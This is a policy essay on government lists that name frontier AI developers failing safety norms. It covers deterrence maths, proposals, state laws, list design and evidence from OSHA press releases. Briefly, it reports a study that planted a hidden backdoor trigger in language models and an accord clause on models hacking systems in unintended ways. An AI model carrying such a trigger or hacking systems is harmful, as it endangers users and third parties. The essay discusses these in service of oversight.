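# Government lists of AI developers that fail safety norms, and the rapid sanctions that follow

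## What designation is and why governments consider it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Khan (2026) counts roughly five in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of an OpenAI policy paper with the same title. A safety norm is a rule, code or public commitment about safe AI development that a government can use to judge such a company. It might be a state law on publishing test results, or a developer's own promise to report serious incidents. Designation is an official decision that puts a named developer in a category, such as cooperating or non-cooperating, with stated consequences.

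A recent American order has most of these features, since it names a company, puts it in a category and attaches consequences. On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published a decision against DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's weekly bulletin, the order treats DeepSeek's products as a supply chain risk and requires federal civilian agencies to remove them and stop buying them. Companies that sell to the government must also keep DeepSeek out of their own systems, including tools that others have built on its open-source code. The department acted on data security grounds, fearing that government employees' data would end up on servers in China. A safety designation would use the same kind of order against a developer that failed safety norms.

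An imagined case illustrates the remaining terms. A developer has promised to publish safety tests with every new model, but releases its latest model without publishing any. The rules apply to the developer only if its size, spending or computing power is above the *coverage threshold*. If the government publishes the lapse without attaching a legal penalty, that is *naming*. A *formal sanction* is a legal consequence, such as a fine, an exclusion from government purchasing, a licence requirement or a suspension. It follows once the developer passes the *trigger threshold*, the amount or kind of failure specified in the rules, which could be one missing report or three.

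The company may get a *cure period*, which is time to correct the failure before the next consequence. If it accepts supervision during that period, the government may put it on a *grey list*, a public category for companies that have shortcomings and have agreed to fix them. If waiting looks dangerous, an *interim measure* can take effect before the case is fully decided. If the company did publish its tests and the agency overlooked them, the listing was a *false designation*. *Delisting* is removal from a negative list through correction, a successful challenge or expiry.

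### Four jobs for a list

Governments can want quite different things from a public list, and a list that does one job well may do another badly.

The most obvious purpose of designation is to inform customers and investors. A hospital that buys access to a model cannot run its own tests for dangerous capabilities, and neither can a pension fund that buys the developer's shares. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a searchable public database that gives every registered model a unique identifier, a digital certificate and a logo for the developer to display. The registry would record what developers report about their models but set no safety standard, so a model with the logo could still be dangerous. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that any government could certify a model as safe, because developers cannot predict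 their own models' failures even with full access. He argues that certification provides "at most a false sense of security". This criticism applies less to a list of failures than to a list of safe companies, because an agency can check whether a developer skipped a required test without predicting how the model will behave.

Careful developers are a second audience for the list. A company that spends two months on testing wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, and the list can assure it of that only if every serious competitor has been examined.

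Deterrence works earlier, on a developer that has not yet failed. The developer must expect that a failure will lead to a listing and that the listing will harm it. Predictability matters more here than fine gradations, which an investor might value.

Finally, a list can trigger a legal consequence, as in the DeepSeek order, where designation itself brings the purchasing ban into effect. A list used this way must make clear who is on it and who is not. Mistakes also do more harm, since a company listed in error loses contracts as well as reputation.

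### Two developers and a penalty

The case for deterrence rests on a claim about competition. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes his own industry as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress outpaces understanding.

A small model shows why such a race could reduce safety work even among people who value it. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to do the full safety work before a release or cut it. Cutting saves time and wins customers from a slower rival. The payoffs are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and larger numbers are better.

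| No penalty | B does the full work | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A does the full work | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for cutting. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both cut and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, which would make the outcome in the bottom right corner worse than it looks.

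Now let a government designate any developer that cuts, with a sanction that costs it 2 and is certain to follow.

| Certain penalty of 2 | B does the full work | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A does the full work | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A cuts | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B does the full safety work, A's payoff is 3 for doing the same and 2 for cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A's payoff is 1 for doing the full work and 0 for cutting corners too. The full work is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other.

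Real sanctions are not certain. Let *p* be the chance that the government catches and lists a developer that cuts, *q* the chance that it wrongly lists a careful one, and *S* the cost of the sanction. Against a careful rival, A expects 3 − *qS* from the full work and 4 − *pS* from cutting. The full work wins when

(*p* − *q*) × *S* > 1

and the same condition holds against a rival that cuts. With no false designations and a one-in-four chance of catching a real failure, the sanction has to cost more than 4. With a one-in-two chance and one careful developer in ten listed by mistake, it has to cost more than 2.5. And if the government lists careful and careless developers equally often, no sanction deters anyone, however large. Accuracy is therefore part of what makes a penalty work, as well as a matter of fairness to the company.

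This argument assumes that the first table describes the industry correctly, which Lyons would dispute. He argues that developers have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police when the stakes are high". His example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its Mythos model after in-house testing showed that it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. No government had ordered this. If a developer that cuts corners alone already loses enough reputation to lower its payoff from 4 to 2.5, a developer facing a careful rival will be careful too, even without a penalty. But it will still cut corners if it expects its rival to, because 2 is more than 1. The two developers then need information about each other, which a list could supply without sanctions. The Mythos decision is evidence for Lyons's view, but it is one decision by one company, and the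 argument for sanctions concerns whichever developer is least inclined to act that way.

### What the existing proposals contain

Several proposals include parts of a designation regime. The four most important parts to compare are a public list, a definition of which failures trigger a sanction, a deadline for imposing the sanction, and an appeal.

The oldest of these proposals came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register generative models above a threshold slightly higher than the capabilities of GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. The penalty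 for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would be, at a minimum, de-registration, which would cost a developer all its lawful customers because of the ban on use. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly also expected the registry to help distinguish between companies, since those that evade so light a duty "merit more careful scrutiny".

A year later, McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues turned this into a more detailed design. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered or face fines in proportion to their use and, for large organizations, their turnover. This duty could start six to twelve months after the registry opens, to give customers time to learn about it. Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed daily sum. McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues still regard the loss of customers as the main incentive and the fines as secondary.

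*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Martian, proposes a different norm. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to release, within one to three months, an "analog model", a small open version with 0.5 to 5 percent of the original's parameters. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the small model and apply them to the large one. A regulator could fine a laboratory that failed to comply, temporarily suspend its future releases, or publish a notice of non-compliance.

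This norm is easy to monitor because anyone can see whether a developer has released the small model. The paper puts the direct cost at about $93,000 for an analog with eight billion parameters. The norm's safety value is harder to establish. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models. A correction learned on a model with half a billion parameters then cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent in models with 1.5 and 3 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and the paper acknowledges that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale.

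In June 2026 two frontier developers published their own blueprints for US law, and the two differ on the central point. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. As one option for enforcement, it describes an agency that could act on four violations:

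- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards in place.

Only the last of the four violations concerns how dangerous a model is. The other three are failures of procedure, which an agency can establish without settling that question. The remedies range from fines, to a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, to limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible restraints on the agency. It might have to go to court for every remedy, or be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk, and developers could seek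 expedited judicial review. If the danger were imminent, a remedy could start provisionally and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework does not say how long that period should be.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also sets out federal obligations, including risk evaluations, annual audits, incident reports and security for model files. It calls for "enforceable consequences" but does not name them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable ones before public release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this is "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", and that it is weakest when the evaluator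 is busiest. One provision comes close to designation because it would attach a market consequence to a developer's status. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation, or buy products that rely on them for sensitive work.

Hassabis proposes a designation that he expects to carry "significant prestige", unlike a list of developers that fail safety norms. Any organization would earn the title "Frontier Lab" by building a model that reaches certain benchmark scores. Frontier Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release; later, a model would have to pass the assessment to enter the US market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on aviation regulation, that can block releases from the first day, while Hassabis prefers an industry-funded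 body under federal oversight, modeled on the one that supervises US stockbrokers.

| Proposal | List | Trigger | Deadline for the sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Register of compliant models, details confidential | Deceptive or inadequate disclosure | None | None |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Single notices of non-compliance | Failure to release the small model, with no scale of breaches | None | None |
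| Anthropic | None | Four violations | None | Expedited court review, as an option |
| OpenAI | None | Non-compliance, with consequences left open | None | No blocking decision to appeal against |
| Hassabis | "Frontier Labs", by capability | Failing the assessment, at the later stage | None | None |

None of the five specifies all four parts. Anthropic's framework has the most developed trigger and the only appeal, but no list. The Carnegie proposal has a list and a trigger but gives the developer no way to contest de-registration. None of the five sets deadlines, which matter for the payoff table because the sanction has to outweigh a gain that the developer gets on the day of release.

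### The main objections

Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, argues against a reported White House plan to vet models before release. He predicts "significant harm to innovation and competition" because developers would standardize their products to satisfy the licensing authority. The same objection applies to designation wherever a developer's good standing depends on passing a test before release.

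He also expects the largest companies to gain, because they "can absorb those costs much more easily than startups". Khan sees another route to capture in OpenAI's plan for the government to develop its measurements with the developers it will measure. In her words, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime."

Anthropic's text reflects a fear of political abuse. It would forbid an agency to favour or burden a developer "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record". The company has reason to want this protection because, as Quartz reports, the government put it on a national security blacklist after it refused certain military uses of its models. Politics can also keep a company off a list. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved those companies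 for the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it, but that the Trump administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing.

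## Choosing the norms and building the public list

A government needs a safety norm before it can list developers that fail it. Several candidates exist, with much the same requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and pledges as they stood in June 2026. Four duties recur: writing a safety framework (a plan for handling severe risks), publishing it, assessing a model's dangerous capabilities, and reducing the risks found in that assessment.

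The candidate norms differ much more in how precisely they define a failure. If an outsider cannot tell a breach from a difference of opinion, the agency will often struggle to do so too. This raises the chance of listing a careful developer, which is *q* in the deterrence condition above.

### Pledges

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. But each company decides for itself what is intolerable, so a critic who thinks a threshold is too high can't report it as a breach.

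The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is vaguer. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to have robust internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. An outsider could confirm that a committee or an auditor exists if the company announced it, but the commitments do not include publishing the auditor's name or findings.

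The clause on hacking looks more concrete. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its wording, under which the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company whose model broke into another company's servers would appear to have breached this clause, but it could answer that it promised controls, and that these were robust even though one attack got past them. Nobody could settle the argument from the text, which specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which a government could use for a list if they turn out to be precise.

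In its present form, the US framework for reviewing models before release, which officials presented to developers in August 2026, is of no use for building a public list. The framework is voluntary and exempts open models, and the executive order behind it called for it to be classified, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*. So if a developer releases a model without review, an outsider cannot know whether the developer refused or the model fell outside the criteria. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

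### A code backed by law

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers must still meet the legal duties it covers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign can show compliance by following the code, while those that don't must show it another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

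Those companies must send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The public gets summaries at most, so the regulator can find breaches that a customer or a rival could not, and readers of an EU list of failures would largely have to trust the regulator. The code also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws. CSIS notes that EU rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, whereas the state laws concern mass casualties and very large economic losses. A developer could meet California's norm and fail the European one, so each list entry has to name the norm the developer failed.

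### Statutes

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the bill published by the New York State Senate impose nearly identical core duties. A large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

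Outsiders can easily check whether a developer met this duty by seeing if the report was online on the release date. They can also tell when a report has been redacted, because a developer that removes trade secrets or security details must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Whether a developer has followed its own safety framework is harder to judge. Both laws require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which makes their promises legally binding but also lets them set the norms by which the state will judge them. A company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and to delay any model that gives expert help, could clearly break that promise, while one that promises only to consider appropriate tests could not. A list that counted only broken frameworks would therefore favour companies that promise less. A developer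 can also weaken its framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

New York's wording gives an agency slightly stronger grounds for finding a failure, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each of ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the risks of using models internally. California requires them only to describe how they "approach" the same ten. In both states, a false statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, so a finding of deception requires evidence of what the company knew. Both states also receive the assessments of models in internal use confidentially, so only an official could establish a failure in that area.

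The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of safety compliance to similar requirements. Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation, but removed it before the final texts. An auditor with access to internal records can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which nobody can learn from its website. The Illinois law is therefore the best basis for listing breaches of a company's own framework, as long as the auditor's conclusions reach the agency that keeps the list.

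A developer can publish every document on time and still release a dangerous model, and a careful developer can miss a deadline by a week. The agency should therefore specify in each entry whether the failure concerns paperwork or danger, but it should keep the duties that have deadlines. An agency that starts with those duties will make few mistakes and can add audit findings as they become available.

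### Who falls under the norm

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model has some basic duties, but the full duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's first version instead defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Frontier models included some made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one or its output), for which the threshold was a computing cost of $5 million. The legislature then switched from computing spending to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this narrowed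 the group of developers with additional duties.

The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would replace model thresholds with a trigger based on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

Three invented developers show how much depends on this choice. All three sell their models in California, New York and the EU.

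- Northfield is a start-up. It trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of $300 million. Its revenue is $40 million, and it spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and development.
- Calder is an established company with revenue of $3 billion and AI research spending of $2 billion. Its largest model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and gets its best results by computing for a long time before it answers.
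- Juniper distilled a small model from a much larger one, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations at a cost of $8 million. It has revenue of $60 million and spends $80 million on research.

| Rule | Northfield | Calder | Juniper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, basic duties: over 10²⁶ operations | In | Out | Out |
| California and New York, full duties: the same, and revenue over $500 million | Out | Out | Out |
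| New York's first version: over $100 million spent on training frontier models | In | Out | Out |
| EU: over 10²⁵ operations | In | In | Out, unless the Commission designates it |
| A company rule: over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | In | In | Out |

None of the three has the full duties in California or New York. Northfield must publish a basic report with details such as its model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to summarize its risk assessments. New York's civil penalties for safety violations apply only to large frontier developers, so a public listing might be the only consequence if Northfield skips even the basic report. That changes in the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

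Calder's case resembles an example that Ball and Ramakrishnan use to argue against compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models improve with more computing time per question, which a threshold based on training doesn't measure. A spending rule covers Calder however it builds its models.

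Juniper falls outside nearly all of these rules. New York's first version would have counted its distilled model as a frontier model, but the company had not spent enough to be a large developer. Whether Juniper stays below the other compute thresholds depends on whether they count the computing power used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question, and two states might answer it differently. Counting that computing power could raise Juniper's total several times over. A spending rule does not cover Juniper either, so only the Commission's power to designate smaller models case by case can reach it. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that this could require another law.

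Another test for a public list is whether outsiders can work out who is covered. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises each developer to write a memorandum recording its computing assumptions, its affiliates' revenue and its connections to New York. Most of those facts are in the company's own files, where outsiders can't see them, and a private company's research budget is just as hard for them to see. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem every year when it recommends changes to the definitions, with the aim of letting parties other than the developer verify them. Until outsiders can do so, the agency should publish the names of all covered developers and why each is covered.

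A rule that combines computing power with revenue or spending, as Anthropic's blueprint does, would probably work best. Anthropic's version would include Northfield and Calder. A separate power to designate particular models could deal with cases like Juniper.

### Positive, negative and tiered lists

Suppose a norm covers ten developers and the agency has examined four, of which two met the norm and two failed. A *positive list* names the two that met it, so a customer can't tell the two that failed from the six the agency hasn't examined. A *negative list* names the two that failed, so the six unexamined developers look as good as the two that passed. A *tiered list* names all ten and gives each a category.

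A positive list suits a buyer who may purchase only from approved companies, but it is a poor basis for sanctions because a company's absence doesn't show that it failed. A negative list is better for sanctions because the agency has to make a case against each company it names. But the agency may well start with the best-known developers, in which case their failures will appear first and lesser-known rivals will gain customers because they haven't been examined. The tiered list avoids this problem and lets careful developers see how their competitors are rated, which they want to know. It also takes more work, because the agency has to defend ten decisions instead of two.

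A tiered list needs separate labels for situations that are easy to confuse, such as refusing to sign a voluntary code and breaching one. In July 2025 Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU code, which he said created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta was entitled to refuse, so an agency that recorded the refusal as a breach would be making a voluntary code compulsory without any vote, and Meta would have a good case in court. But leaving the refusal out would be unfair to the companies that signed, since only they can break the code's commitments. A separate label for refusal solves both problems. It has to name the code, because in August 2026 Meta accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo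 per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

"Not yet assessed" is the label agencies will be most tempted to omit, because it shows how much work they have left. The EU has many companies still to assess. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Arab48, reports that the Commission sent questions about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, in late August 2026 and was reviewing their replies by October. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information does not establish a violation. There is a case for withholding the names, because many readers would mistake a notice of inquiry for a verdict. An agency can keep such companies under "not yet assessed" until it has a finding.

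Five labels would cover most cases:

- *Met the norm*, with the date of the assessment;
- *Breach found*, with the status of any correction;
- *Declined to sign*, with the code in question and whether the developer has shown compliance in another way;
- *Signed in part*, with the chapters the developer accepted;
- *Not yet assessed*, with the date by which the agency expects to finish.

### Lists that already exist

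The EU code's list of signatories is the nearest thing to a public list of cooperating developers. In September 2026 the European Commission named 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. It listed xAI as signing only the safety and security chapter, so xAI must show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reports that xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta is absent because it refused to sign. Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent, but the list doesn't show whether they refused, are undecided or think the code doesn't apply to them.

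The list also has no record of departures. It had over 25 names soon after the code opened for signature. An April 2026 copy on the European Commission's site begins with the company Accexible, which was no longer listed by September, with no explanation. The company may have withdrawn, merged or changed its name.

Signing a code of practice does not prove compliance. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that the Commission explicitly said adherence to the labelling code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A list of cooperating developers should likewise distinguish those that have promised to cooperate from those that an official has examined.

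A second EU list concerns capability. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. After such a designation, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and another six months before asking again if the Commission keeps the designation. Each request must give new, objective and detailed reasons.

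This list includes developers because they have built a powerful model, no matter how carefully they behave. Anyone who treated it as a blacklist would avoid some of the most careful companies in the industry. Part of its reassessment rule is still worth copying. Requiring new reasons stops a company from filing the same complaint every week, but a six-month wait would be too long for a company that has already corrected a failure and is losing customers over it.

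New York will have a public register as well. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires each large frontier developer to file a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and to renew it at least every two years. The filing portal is already open. From January 1, 2027, the responsible office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The statement doesn't cover safety, so a developer could break every safety duty in the act and still be on the register. But the register could supply the names for a tiered list, and a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University could supply the findings. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review safety frameworks.

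China uses a register of this kind to determine who may operate. Companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the services that have completed this filing, so customers can check whether a service is lawful. However, the register lists services rather than developers, and much of the assessment behind each entry is about whether the output contains forbidden content. The entries give little information about how a developer handles the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

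Other schemes certify the people or processes behind a model. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would help an agency decide whose evidence to accept. Any developer can seek private certification. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. These certifiers examine a company's management processes, and the public does not normally hear about companies that applied and failed.

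### A specimen entry

Suppose Northfield's revenue reaches $700 million in 2027, so New York's full duties apply to it in 2028. In April 2028 it releases a new model with a report that omits the required summary of its risk assessments. New York's law has no negative list or cure period, so both are hypothetical in the entry below. The 30 days are only an example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Northfield AI, Inc., with its affiliates |
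| Label | Breach found; correction pending |
| Ground for coverage | Model trained with over 10²⁶ operations; revenue of $700 million in 2027 |
| Norm | New York General Business Law § 1421(3)(b): publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments no later than release |
| Finding | Northfield released its model on April 3, 2028, and the accompanying report has no such summary. The agency has made no finding on whether the model is dangerous. |
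| Evidence | Dated copies of the release notice and the report; Northfield's letter of April 20 |
| Developer's reply | Northfield states that it removed the summary for security reasons. The published report mentions no redaction. |
| Date of finding | May 2, 2028 |
| Cure period | 30 days, ending June 1, 2028 |
| Review date | June 8, 2028 |

The evidence field lets a journalist or a rival repeat the agency's check, and lets Northfield point out any document the agency overlooked. Northfield's reply matters because it raises a real defence. The law allows redactions for security, but it also requires the developer to disclose that it made them, so the entry records a breach that Northfield could correct in an afternoon. On June 8 the agency must check again and either change the label or explain why it stays.

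## What naming achieves without a penalty

Suppose the agency can publish Northfield's entry but cannot fine the company or restrict its sales. The cost *S* in the deterrence condition, (*p* − *q*) × *S* > 1, then comes entirely from how other people respond to the entry. Customers may leave, employees may resign and investors may ask for better terms. Naming costs the agency little and needs little legal power, but the agency cannot control how large *S* is.

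### Who might react

Customers can react strongly to a warning when a close substitute is available. In 2007, just after researchers linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart risks, the US Food and Drug Administration gave it a boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind, but left it on sale. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Avandia's share of prescriptions in its class of drugs then fell from 56 to 19 percent among Medicaid patients in the Northeast. Doctors could prescribe a similar drug instead, and many companies that buy access to an AI model could likewise switch to a rival's.

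However, the risk of taking Avandia fell on the patient. If Northfield omits its summary of catastrophic risks, a law firm that drafts contracts with its model gets the same drafts as before, and most of the danger falls on people outside the firm. Customers will probably react much more to a listing for leaked data than to one for a missing biosecurity test. Famous brands may be an exception, because they fear association with a supplier's failure. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after a US safety agency publicized its violations, although the people at risk were the manufacturer's own workers.

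Naming probably puts the most pressure on frontier developers through their employees, since skilled researchers are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing their equity. OpenAI then removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. It said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. No regulator had ordered the change. But the employees had money at stake, which they would not have if the dispute were over a missing test report.

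For now, a listing creates only weak pressure from investors and insurers. Investors' influence depends on who pays for the research. A start-up that needs a new funding round every year has to answer investors' questions about a listing, whereas Google and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses. Some investors may even see a skipped test as a sign that a developer moves quickly. Insurers could charge listed developers higher premiums, but they have few past AI losses to base prices on, and a rich developer can go without insurance.

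Legislators react slowly, but they can do more than anyone else on this list. A dated record of failures gives them cases to cite when they propose a law, and a developer that expects this may try to prevent the law by correcting a failure. Finally, rivals may improve because they fear being named next, which is the effect researchers have measured best.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

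The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a small fraction of workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, which covered less than one percent of the eight million workplaces under their rules. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It kept these cut-offs secret, so employers could not aim to stay just below them.

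Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but the local newspaper was more likely to report on the first. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at *other* workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of each factory.

Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* sets out the calculation. Workplaces near a site just above the cut-off had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than workplaces near a site just below it. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of the press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations. This is a 73 percent fall from the comparison group's average of 2.36.

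Several checks support the result. When Johnson replaced the real cut-off with arbitrary ones, the effect disappeared. Two regions used the $40,000 rule before 2009, and in those years he found the effect only there. Serious accidents fell too. Nearby workplaces in other sectors did not improve, which suggests that managers responded only to news about businesses like their own. The named sites themselves seem to have improved, but the sample was small and Johnson treats that result as suggestive.

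Johnson's most famous estimate, of how many extra inspections OSHA would need to match one press release, rose from at least 40 in the draft to 210 in the published article. The draft's estimate left out workplaces more than five kilometres away and those that inspectors never visited. Either estimate suggests that publicity costs much less than the inspections needed to match it.

Johnson found the improvement only where labour unions were strong, including at workplaces that had no union. He concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, adds that coverage in local news outlets made the press releases more effective. AI researchers rarely have unions, but they can resign and find work elsewhere within weeks, which gives them similar leverage.

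The study is limited as evidence about frontier developers because OSHA had fined the sites on both sides of the cut-off. Johnson therefore measured what publicity adds to a fine of about $40,000, not the effect of publicity alone. His draft cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that environmental inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across a state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. However, a former director of OSHA recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

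The other difference is that there are only a handful of frontier developers. OSHA's press releases reached many managers who had not known the agency might publicize their violations. Frontier developers would all know about an AI list from its first day and read every entry. The first listing might therefore have a large effect on rivals, and the tenth very little. Johnson's method could not measure this either, because it needs many companies just above and just below a cut-off.

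### The money-laundering grey list

Listing also moves much larger sums of money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and evaluates how well countries meet them. It puts a country on its grey list when the country has serious shortcomings and agrees to a plan with deadlines for fixing them. It then reviews the country's progress, and removes the country from the list after confirming on a site visit that the plan is substantially complete. The FATF announces additions and removals every February, June and October.

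Countries that fail to act and do not cooperate go on a separate black list, and the FATF calls on other countries to take measures against them. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries and the black list had two, Iran and North Korea.

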